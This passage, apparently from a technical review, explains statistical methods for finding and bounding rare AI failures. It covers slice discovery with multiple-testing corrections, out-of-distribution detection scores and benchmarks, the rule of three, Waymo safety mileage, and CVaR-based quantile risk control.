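A search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is equally accurate on every group and a developer tests each group at the usual 5% significance level. With m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m. Chung and colleagues calculate this as 34% for eight tests. For 100 tests it is 99.4%, and the developer should expect about five false alarms. Real groups overlap, so the tests aren't independent and the 99.4% is only a rough guide.

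One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of 100 groups must pass at 0.05%. That makes small groups very hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it allows some false alarms and aims to limit their share of the reported groups. Slice Finder uses a method called α-investing, which uses part of an error budget on each test and regains some with each discovery. This suits a search where the total number of tests is unknown in advance.

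The other remedy is to retest each flagged group on fresh data. If the first round flags five groups by luck and each has a 5% chance of being flagged again, 0.25 false alarms remain on average. Fresh data also give a less biased estimate of the worst group's score.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried this on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, using 160 questions that required finding a code in linked tables. They split the questions in half. In the first half, they compared error rates on questions with and without each property, such as needing a long chain of lookups. They then shuffled the property labels among the questions to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance. Properties with larger gaps than this were tested on the second half, where they had to show a gap of at least ten percentage points in the same direction. Six did, and five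 of these involved long chains. For the long-chain property by itself, the gap shrank from 67 points in the first half to 48 in the second.

The same procedure confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, although another slice-finding algorithm, SliceLine, reported groups with high error rates there. Some of those groups may still be real, because the procedure can miss true differences in samples of this size. In simulations with similar sample sizes, it confirmed a true difference of ten points less than 4% of the time, and it reached 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points.

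It also let some false patterns through. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in one of the benchmarks so that no real pattern remained, the first half produced at least one false finding in 23.0% of runs. The check on the second half cut this to 8.5%. With the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the rates were 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it, so a developer may as well use it.

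Confirmation is therefore worthwhile, but it needs a lot of data. Splitting a small group's 20 test cases in half leaves ten for each round, and ten cases can confirm only a very large performance gap.

### Whether people understand the groups

A developer usually has to describe a group in words before acting on it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can do this correctly. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 pictures containing an object, such as a train or broccoli, that a model often failed to detect. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students wrote down where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct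 if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that object in general.

| Source of pictures | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each, so the percentages are weak evidence about the rarest groups.

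Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of a group's pictures. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a larger group that the model mostly handles well. For example, 20 missed trains in the snow don't show that the model generally misses trains in the snow. Students also disagreed with each other. The three who saw the same group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups, and gave three different ones for 30%.

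This is a serious objection to inferring causes from a page of pictures, but the study's own method mostly addresses it. A developer can collect more cases that fit the description, including ones the model gets right, and measure accuracy again.

### Language models that propose groups

Newer methods have a language model suggest the groups, so that each one starts with a description. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares the average vector of images that a classifier gets right with that of images it gets wrong. It retrieves the captions or medical report sentences that best match the difference, and GPT-4o uses them to propose features the classifier may rely on. It then checks whether errors rise when each feature is absent. For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the same misleading clue that a radiologist had found by hand. Ghosh and colleagues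 report a 50% improvement in precision-at-10 over Domino and another method on medical images.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to list attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, and then to tag every picture. It searches combinations of tags much as Slice Finder searches columns, and skips any combination with fewer than ten pictures. It found about 500 failing groups for CLIP, more than most teams could investigate.

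Zhang and colleagues at Apple aim for a shorter list with GH-ESD, a method in which a language model proposes specific conditions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which handles images and text, scores how well each object fits the condition. The program keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. To test the method, three specialists defined 21 failing groups for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours labelling examples for these and for 21 more groups in a related task.

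GH-ESD scored 0.73 on precision-at-10, against 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD reported 102 groups, of which 74% matched one of the specialists' groups, and together they covered 90% of the specialists' groups. HiBug2 reported 3,666 groups, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the specialists' groups.

These figures probably overstate how well GH-ESD would do in practice. The researchers replaced all errors outside the specialists' groups with correct answers, so there were no stray errors to mislead the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote GH-ESD's proposals and then judged whether the groups matched. Still, a person could check a list of 102 mostly relevant groups, but not a list of 3,666.

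Most of this evidence concerns images. For language models, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a limited number of human labels to group related errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically searches for questions that a language model gets wrong and then clusters the failures. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. The paper treats the number of clusters as a sign of how varied a model's failures are, but more errors would tend to produce more clusters even if the failures were no more varied.

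All these methods require examples to group or test. Chen and colleagues try to predict failing groups that the test set does not contain, partly by substituting one tag for another. The performance of their image classifiers fell by as much as 64.6% on pictures they obtained to check the predictions.

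## How can software tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Out-of-distribution detection gives every input an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the input is, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Unlike slice discovery, which needs test cases with correct answers, computing these scores requires only the trained model and, in some cases, its training data. A developer can therefore score live requests before anyone knows the right answer.

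An input can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, it belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, such as a photo of a car given to an animal classifier. In a covariate shift, it belongs to one of those classes but looks different from the training examples, such as a blurred photo of a dog. Most detectors look for semantic shifts, where every answer the model can give is wrong. The developer usually sets the detector's threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, which requires no examples of outliers.

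### Four anomaly scores

An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer combines the features into one raw output per class, and the softmax function converts the raw outputs f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^fᵢ / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

The simplest anomaly score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, with a low value suggesting an outlier. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this score can help rank inputs even when it is too high to take literally as a measure of confidence. The paper's classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but a correctly classified digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

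Softmax discards some information, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between raw outputs. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces 10, 5 and 5 for one picture and 3, −2 and −2 for another. The differences are the same, so the top probability is 98.7% for both. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses the overall level:

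energy = −log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

The logarithm is 10.01 for the first picture and 3.01 for the second, so the energies are −10.01 and −3.01. The second picture's higher energy suggests that it is the outlier. Liu and colleagues report a real case where a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers familiar inputs' energy, a score computed from the classifier's raw outputs. However, the training loss depends only on the differences between those outputs. Adding 7 to all of them changes the energy but not the loss, so training does not directly set the energy's level, and whether energy helps has to be checked on each model. It helped on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Across six collections of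 outliers, the average share mistaken for familiar inputs fell from 51% to 33% when energy replaced softmax confidence as the score.

Two other scores measure distances between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of the training examples in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. They also estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within classes and which of them vary together. For an input with features z, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

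min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix makes distance relative to normal variation. If one feature typically varies by 10 units and another, unrelated feature by 1, a picture 10 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if the difference is along the first feature and 100 if it is along the second.

This method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, and that these distributions all have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and rejected the assumption of normality. Their own score makes neither assumption. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first keeps one odd training example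 from making a strange input look familiar.

On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues found that the top-probability score missed 58% of outliers on average, energy and Mahalanobis distance each missed 38%, and nearest-neighbour distance missed 29%. The rates again varied widely by type of image, with Mahalanobis distance missing 9% of house numbers but 84% of photographs of places.

### Two measures of a detector

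AUROC, the area-under-the-curve measure from the X-ray studies, is here the probability that a detector scores a random outlier as more unusual than a random normal input. An AUROC of 0.5 is still no better than guessing.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR@95 measures performance at a single threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard benchmark for this field, defines FPR@95 as the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Liu, Sun and their colleagues define it as the share of outliers the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. The two versions can give different numbers for the same detector, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

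Neither measure accounts for how common outliers are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. When outliers are as rare as they are in live traffic, almost all the alarms from a detector with an excellent AUROC can be false.

### Results on current benchmarks

OpenOOD separates near outliers, which resemble the training data, from far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are photographs of other objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. Papers from 2026 still use the top-probability score as their baseline. The CIFAR figures below come from *AOE* (2026). The figures for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

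| Training data | Outliers | AUROC | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.88 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.91 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.80 | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.78 | 59% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.85 | 51% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.88, the CIFAR-10 detector would have to flag almost half of all normal pictures to catch 95% of the near outliers. In CIFAR-100, the far outliers are slightly harder to detect than the near ones, so an input that looks obviously foreign to a person can still be difficult for a detector. The near and far labels for ImageNet are partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues assigned them based on how well detectors did on those outlier sets.

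More elaborate scores are not reliably better. On CIFAR-10, *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.84 on near outliers and 0.90 on far ones, both below the simple baseline. On ImageNet it averages only 0.74 on far outliers, with 0.90 on textures and 0.64 on photographs of plants. The ImageNet result may be unfair to the method, because OpenOOD runs the original version, which lacks a later step that scales all feature vectors to the same length (*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, 2026). *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which includes newer versions, finds that a score from the Mahalanobis family is the best of 21 detectors, or within 2.3 points of the best, on every classifier it covers.

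Models trained on both images and text have made obvious outliers much easier to detect, but outliers that resemble the normal data are still difficult. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a detector with an FPR@95 of 0.00% for handwritten digits and 37% for CIFAR-100 photographs when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. With ImageNet as the normal data, the figures are 18% for textures and 61% for NINCO, a hand-checked set of near outliers.

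Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmarks. An outlier set may contain pictures of things the classifier does know, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that removing such pictures from 11 popular outlier sets cut the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The same paper introduces a harder set, built from ImageNet's own validation pictures, on which no combination of detector and classifier achieves an FPR@95 below 64.4%. Older benchmarks therefore make ordinary outliers look harder to detect than they are, and may not show how often detectors miss the hardest ones.

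A flawed test can also make a working detector look broken. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposed outliers were memos, but the data that defined "normal" also contained memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from that data and retrained the models, the same detector scored 0.911.

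No single score is best at detecting outliers in every setting, and the best choice seems to depend partly on the classifier. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured how tightly a classifier's features cluster around their class means, along with related properties. It used only these measurements, and no outliers, to predict a shortlist of suitable scores for a new network. The best score on the shortlist closed 55–80% of the gap between any single fixed score and the best possible choice. A developer would still have to pick from the shortlist, and the 55–80% assumes they pick the best score on it.

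### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot fix the mismatch between what the scores measure and what developers want to know. Developers want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Distance scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data, and probability scores measure how uncertain the model is about which of its known classes the input belongs to. Either score can therefore be misleading about whether the input comes from a different distribution.

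Features fail to reveal an outlier when the model never learned what makes it different. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

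A model's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of an outlier, because a model can be unsure about normal inputs and as confident about outliers as it is about normal inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model can reasonably be unsure which label to choose even though the picture is normal. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with real outliers, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got the same spread of confidence as normal pictures. Across 14 models, probability-based scores with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average.

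To measure how much detection error is unavoidable, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal inputs and outliers. Real detectors don't get to train on the outliers they will face, so any errors this classifier still made were ones that the features couldn't resolve. For the largest model they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, that error was a little over 5% on a hard set of near outliers. Much of the additional error in real detectors came from irrelevant features that obscured the useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed from one outlier set to the next, and choosing them required examples of the outliers. For a strong model, then, the unavoidable error is fairly small, but reducing the larger remaining part requires knowing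 in advance what the outliers will be.

The popular remedies have the same difficulty. One is to add an "anything else" class and train it on sample outliers. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the sample outliers. It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outliers. It improved detection on most of the benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted pictures, which the model should have been able to handle.

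Software can also model the training data and flag improbable inputs. A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and outliers follow one centred on 2. Under a perfect model of the normal data, −3 and +3 are equally improbable. But an outlier is far more likely to be at +3, so the best detector would rank higher values as more likely to be outliers, which requires knowing where the outliers are.

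Balachandran largely agrees with this criticism and adds evidence from documents, text and images. In 19 settings free of the memo mistake, a classifier trained with labelled outliers found them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on normal data matched it. The same scores can still serve a more modest purpose. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were the best at catching a classifier's wrong answers on familiar kinds of input. Similar probabilities for two known classes are poor evidence that a picture is unlike the training data, but decent evidence that the answer is wrong. A developer who cares about errors should therefore choose a score by the errors it catches, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

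### From anomaly scores to failure rates

An unreliable detector can still help estimate how many inputs are unlike the training data. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector's outputs to estimate a system's accuracy while it runs, without correct answers for the live inputs.

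Their method starts with the share of recent inputs that the detector flagged, a. That share includes false alarms and leaves out missed outliers, so they correct it using the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f, both measured in advance. The estimated share of shifted inputs is

b = (a − f) / (d − f).

If a detector catches 90% of shifted inputs, wrongly flags 10% of normal ones and has flagged 26% of recent traffic, b is 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%. The next step is an event tree, a diagram that engineers in fields such as nuclear safety use to multiply probabilities along each branch. In its simplest form it gives

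accuracy = (1 − b) × accuracy on normal inputs + b × accuracy on shifted inputs.

One of the study's classifiers was 94% accurate on photographs from its familiar setting and about 25% accurate on photographs from other settings, such as water or rock. If 20% of photographs came from other settings, its estimated accuracy would be 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 25% = 80%, although a conventional test would still give 94%.

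The team simulated live use on five image datasets, varying how often shifted inputs arrived. The estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. When shifts were common, the estimates were often ten times closer than the conventional figure, but when shifts were rare, they were usually no better. The researchers chose the best of six detectors for each dataset, which makes the results look better than they should, because a detector that works on one dataset may fail on another. The top-probability score averaged 90% accuracy across normal and shifted inputs on one dataset but 52% on another, when guessing would average 50%.

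The event tree can also include costs. In a case study on colonoscopy images, the researchers used illustrative costs based on American figures: $635 for a correct detection, $6,735 for a missed polyp, and about $1,900 for sending a case to a clinician. Without a detector, the system cost more than having clinicians check every image when more than about 40% of inputs were shifted. With a detector that sent suspicious images to a clinician, the system cost more only above about 90%. The estimates were less reliable for the system without a detector, and significantly understated its costs at high rates of shift.

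The method has two weaknesses that matter for tail failures. It needs labelled examples of shifted inputs to measure accuracy on them, and those examples may not resemble the shift that actually occurs. In the colonoscopy data, accuracy was above 70% on two outside collections and 33% on a third. The method also cannot detect rare events. If the true false alarm rate in the worked example were 11% instead of 10%, the formula would give an estimate of 1.25% of inputs shifted when none had. An error of that size would hide a shift affecting one input in a million.

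### Large language models

It is unclear what "unlike the training data" means for a chatbot. The developer of an animal classifier can list every training picture, but a large language model learns from a vast amount of text that companies mostly do not disclose. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a request resembles that text or compute its distance to the nearest training examples. Salaudeen and colleagues faced the same problem with vision-language models.

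A business that builds on such a model can choose its own reference set, such as the requests it used for testing, and measure how far each new request is from that set. This distance shows whether a request differs from what the business has tested, which is arguably more useful than knowing whether it differs from the training data. But a request unlike those the business has tested can still closely resemble the model's training data.

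Probabilities also mean something different in a language model, which spreads them over many thousands of possible next words. The highest probability may be low simply because several phrasings are equally good, which would look like uncertainty even on an ordinary question.

Results from smaller language models that sort text into fixed classes are discouraging. Li and colleagues tested a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. When the threshold was set to pass 95% of normal inputs, more than 95% of sentence pairs from a second collection also passed, so the scores were no better than chance. This failure may be harmless, since the second collection poses the same task with the same three labels. But more than 92% of inputs also passed from a third collection, which changes the task by pairing questions with sentences.

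In one of Balachandran's 2026 tests, RoBERTa, another small language model, sorted newsgroup posts by topic. When posts about Mac hardware were the outliers, every detector trained only on normal data had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. A classifier trained with labelled outliers reached 0.88. The Mac posts were probably hard to detect because the collection also has a topic for PC hardware.

Both models differ too much from modern chatbots for these numbers to apply to them. The results do suggest that detectors have trouble recognising new text when its subject is close to that of the training text, and most of what a chatbot receives is close to something it has seen. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues propose extending their failure estimates to language models, using filters for forbidden prompts as the detectors, but they lacked the computing resources and suitable datasets to try it. Other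 researchers apply anomaly scores to a language model's internal states to detect when the reasons for its behaviour have changed, but this is a separate use with its own evidence.

### One input or a whole population

Noticing that a population has changed is much easier than deciding whether one input is an outlier. Suppose anomaly scores follow a bell curve, and a new camera raises every picture's score by half a standard deviation. The AUROC for telling a single new picture from an old one is about 0.64, which is close to useless. The average score of 100 pictures varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so the same change is five times the average's standard deviation and hard to miss.

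A population can also shift without containing any outliers. If a hospital's share of elderly patients rises from a fifth to a half, each new patient still resembles people in the training data, so a detector that looks at patients one at a time is unlikely to flag them. The model's accuracy could still change considerably. Comparing this month's distribution of ages or scores with last month's would reveal the shift.

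Rare outliers are hard to detect from a batch's average score. In a batch of 10,000 inputs, one that scores ten standard deviations above normal moves the average by a thousandth of a standard deviation. Chance typically moves it by ten times as much.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found that larger batches tended to make their detectors more accurate, as long as every batch was either entirely normal or entirely shifted. With mixed batches, the errors in estimated accuracy grew so much that examining inputs one at a time worked better. Batches therefore suit video, since consecutive frames usually shift together. They are less suitable for a cloud service that receives unrelated requests from thousands of users, because nearly all of its batches are mixed.

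## What can a limited test say about rare and severe failures?

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some, and how much room depends on the number of cases. A system that fails independently with probability p on each request passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A developer with n clean results can work out the highest p that would still give such a run a 5% chance:

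(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The system could still fail at a lower rate. If it failed on average once in 10,000 requests, it would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time.

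The upper limit on the failure rate rises with every failure found. It is about 4.7/n after one failure in n tests and 6.3/n after two. In 3,000 tests, one failure raises the limit from one in 1,000 to one in 630.

These limits allow many failures in a large service. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, and at a rate just under that limit, a service handling 2.5 billion messages a day would still produce about 2,500 failures daily. Replaying a million real conversations through a new model without finding a failure would rule out only rates above three in a million.

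### The cost of measuring a rate

Measuring a low failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is below some limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives the arithmetic for a system that fails once in 100,000 requests. With n tests, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Reducing this error to one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, takes about 10 million tests.

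The same result follows from counting failures. Ten million requests contain 100 failures on average, and chance typically moves that count by √100, or 10, so the measured rate will be within 10% of the true rate about two-thirds of the time. To be that close 95% of the time, the developer needs about 384 failures, which takes about 38 million requests. The number of failures needed depends only on the precision wanted, so if a system fails a tenth as often, measuring its failure rate takes ten times as many requests. Methods that steer testing towards likely failures can greatly reduce the number of requests needed, as the next section explains.

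Comparing two models that rarely fail also takes many questions. On one template for maths problems, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* estimates failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, when each model takes a majority vote over 16 answers. The second rate is 2.4 times the first, but on a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, the first model would have a 78% chance of a perfect score and the second a 54% chance. With ordinary random sampling, a tester would need roughly 53,000 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

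### When the assumptions fail

All this arithmetic assumes that tests are independent, that test inputs resemble those in real use, and that the grader makes no mistakes.

Tests stop being independent when a developer reuses prompts. Suppose the 3,000 clean results come from 30 prompts, with 100 answers to each. If failures depend mostly on chance, this is nearly as good as testing 3,000 different prompts. If they depend mostly on the prompt, the developer has effectively run 30 tests, and the model could still fail on up to 9.5% of prompts. Language models seem to be closer to the second case on the maths templates, where 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures on one template occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. The 100 answers to each prompt limit its query-level risk to about 3%, but they provide little evidence about other prompts.

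The same fraction shows how a test can underestimate failures when its inputs differ from real ones. If a test set left out 2/7, the model's measured failure rate on that template would be about a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests from the same set would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

If a grader catches only a share d of failures, a clean test limits the rate to 3/(d × n) instead of 3/n. With a grader that catches half, 3,000 clean results rule out only rates above one in 500. The developer needs a collection of real failures to measure d, and for a very rare failure there may not be one. If a grader can't recognise some kind of failure, its results put no limit on how often that failure happens, however many tests the developer runs.

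False alarms make a system look worse than it is. If the grader wrongly flags one output in 1,000, a perfect system has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a flag. False alarms are easier to correct than missed failures, because a person can find them by reading the few flagged outputs, while finding missed failures requires reading the unflagged ones.

### How many miles a driverless car must drive

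The best-known application of this arithmetic is in road safety. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
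| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that the rate is no higher than human drivers', with no failures along the way | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. They note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components; using that level instead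 of 95% would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It accumulated these miles by running a taxi service, so it gathered most of the evidence after release, much as the 2016 calculation implied it would have to.

That distance is enough to settle the comparison for injuries on the roads where the cars drive. Waymo's figures imply about 180 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,020 expected for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58. Three is a small number, but even the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval would be a reduction of about 85%. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles assumed a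 20% improvement, and a much larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it doesn't report them separately. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo's current total, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the national rate, it would need about 580 million miles, roughly twice its current total, for an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower by any amount. The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes motorways and rural roads.

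Even among more common crashes, some types are too rare to judge. Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. The overall 82% fall in airbag crashes comes largely from junctions, where the cars had 12 against an expected 241.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets in cities without much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so it doesn't measure the safety of a new version on its own. Waymo uses separate checks to approve each release. The company's results do have independent support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28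 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

### Measuring severity

Counting crashes gives a dented bumper the same weight as a death. In 41% of the collisions for which Waymo estimates the change in speed, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour, which usually means dents and scratches. Waymo therefore sorts crashes into severity categories. Another approach is to assign each case a loss, a number that rises with the harm done, and then examine the worst losses.

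Suppose system A loses 1 on each of 100 cases, while system B loses 100 on one case and nothing on the other 99. Both have a mean loss of 1. Two measures from finance describe the tails of their loss distributions.

The 95% value at risk is the smallest number x such that at least 95% of cases lose x or less. The 95% conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean loss among the worst 5% of cases. Both measures can also be calculated for other percentages.

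| Measure | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean loss | 1 | 1 |
| 95% value at risk | 1 | 0 |
| 99% value at risk | 1 | 0 |
| 95% CVaR | 1 | 20 |
| 99% CVaR | 1 | 100 |

B looks like the safer system under value at risk, because that measure excludes everything beyond the cut-off. It would be the same whether the loss from B's single disaster was 100 or 100 million. CVaR includes the disaster because it is the average of B's five worst losses, which are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so it comes to 20.

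CVaR can also limit how high the average loss could be in groups that nobody has labelled. No group that makes up at least 5% of cases can have a higher mean loss than the worst 5%, so a ceiling on the 95% CVaR is also a ceiling on the average loss of every such group. This ceiling can be very loose. When each case is scored only as right or wrong, CVaR is the error rate divided by the share of cases in the tail, capped at 1. In the earlier example of a system with 98% overall accuracy, the worst 2% of cases are almost all errors, so the CVaR is 0.99, even though the failing group was wrong only half the time. CVaR adds information beyond the error rate when some errors are worse than others.

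CVaR is also hard to estimate. If B's disaster occurs in one case in 100 on average, a test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none, and the measured CVaR would be zero. A deployer who wants to make promises about the tail needs an upper limit on CVaR that allows for failures the test may have missed.

### Keeping a tail measure below a limit

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) computes such a limit without assuming anything about the shape of the loss distribution. The deployer runs the system on a calibration set, which consists of cases with known losses, and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The deployer can then count the share of calibration cases at or below each loss, but the share of all future cases at or below that loss is unknown and may be lower.

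The method uses the fact that, if losses vary continuously, the true share of cases below the i-th smallest of n losses follows the same probability distribution for every system. (Ties between losses only make the resulting limits more cautious.) A computer can therefore find minimum shares that all hold together with, say, 95% confidence. The method then treats each case between two neighboring observed losses as if it had the larger loss, and any cases that might lie beyond the largest observed loss as if they had the maximum possible loss. The CVaR of this pessimistic distribution is an upper limit on the true CVaR, and the same distribution gives limits on the mean and on value at risk.

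The rule of three applies again in the simplest case. Suppose losses can range from 0 to 100 and all 100 calibration cases have a loss of 0. With 95% confidence, up to 2.95% of future cases could have a loss above 0, and the method assumes that each of those losses is 100. The worst 5% of cases would then have an average loss of 100 × 2.95 / 5, so the 95% CVaR could be as high as 59. With 3,000 calibration cases, all with a loss of 0, this upper limit falls to 2.

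Calculating an upper limit on CVaR requires a maximum loss. Without one, the few cases that might lie beyond the largest observed loss could be arbitrarily bad, so the limit is infinite. For a wrong refund, a company can use the ticket price as the maximum. For an AI system that might help someone build a weapon, there is no obvious maximum, and any number the company chooses will largely determine the limit.

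A deployer can use the limit to choose between settings. For example, a customer-service company might send an answer to a human whenever an automatic risk score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the worst losses but means more human review, so the company computes the limit on CVaR for several thresholds and picks the highest one whose limit is acceptable. The threshold that looks best among many may do so by chance, so Snell and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, as in the search for failing groups. If the company wants a CVaR of at most 10 on the same scale of 0 to 100, it needs about 600 clean cases to test a single threshold. If it tests ten, each needs about 1,060.

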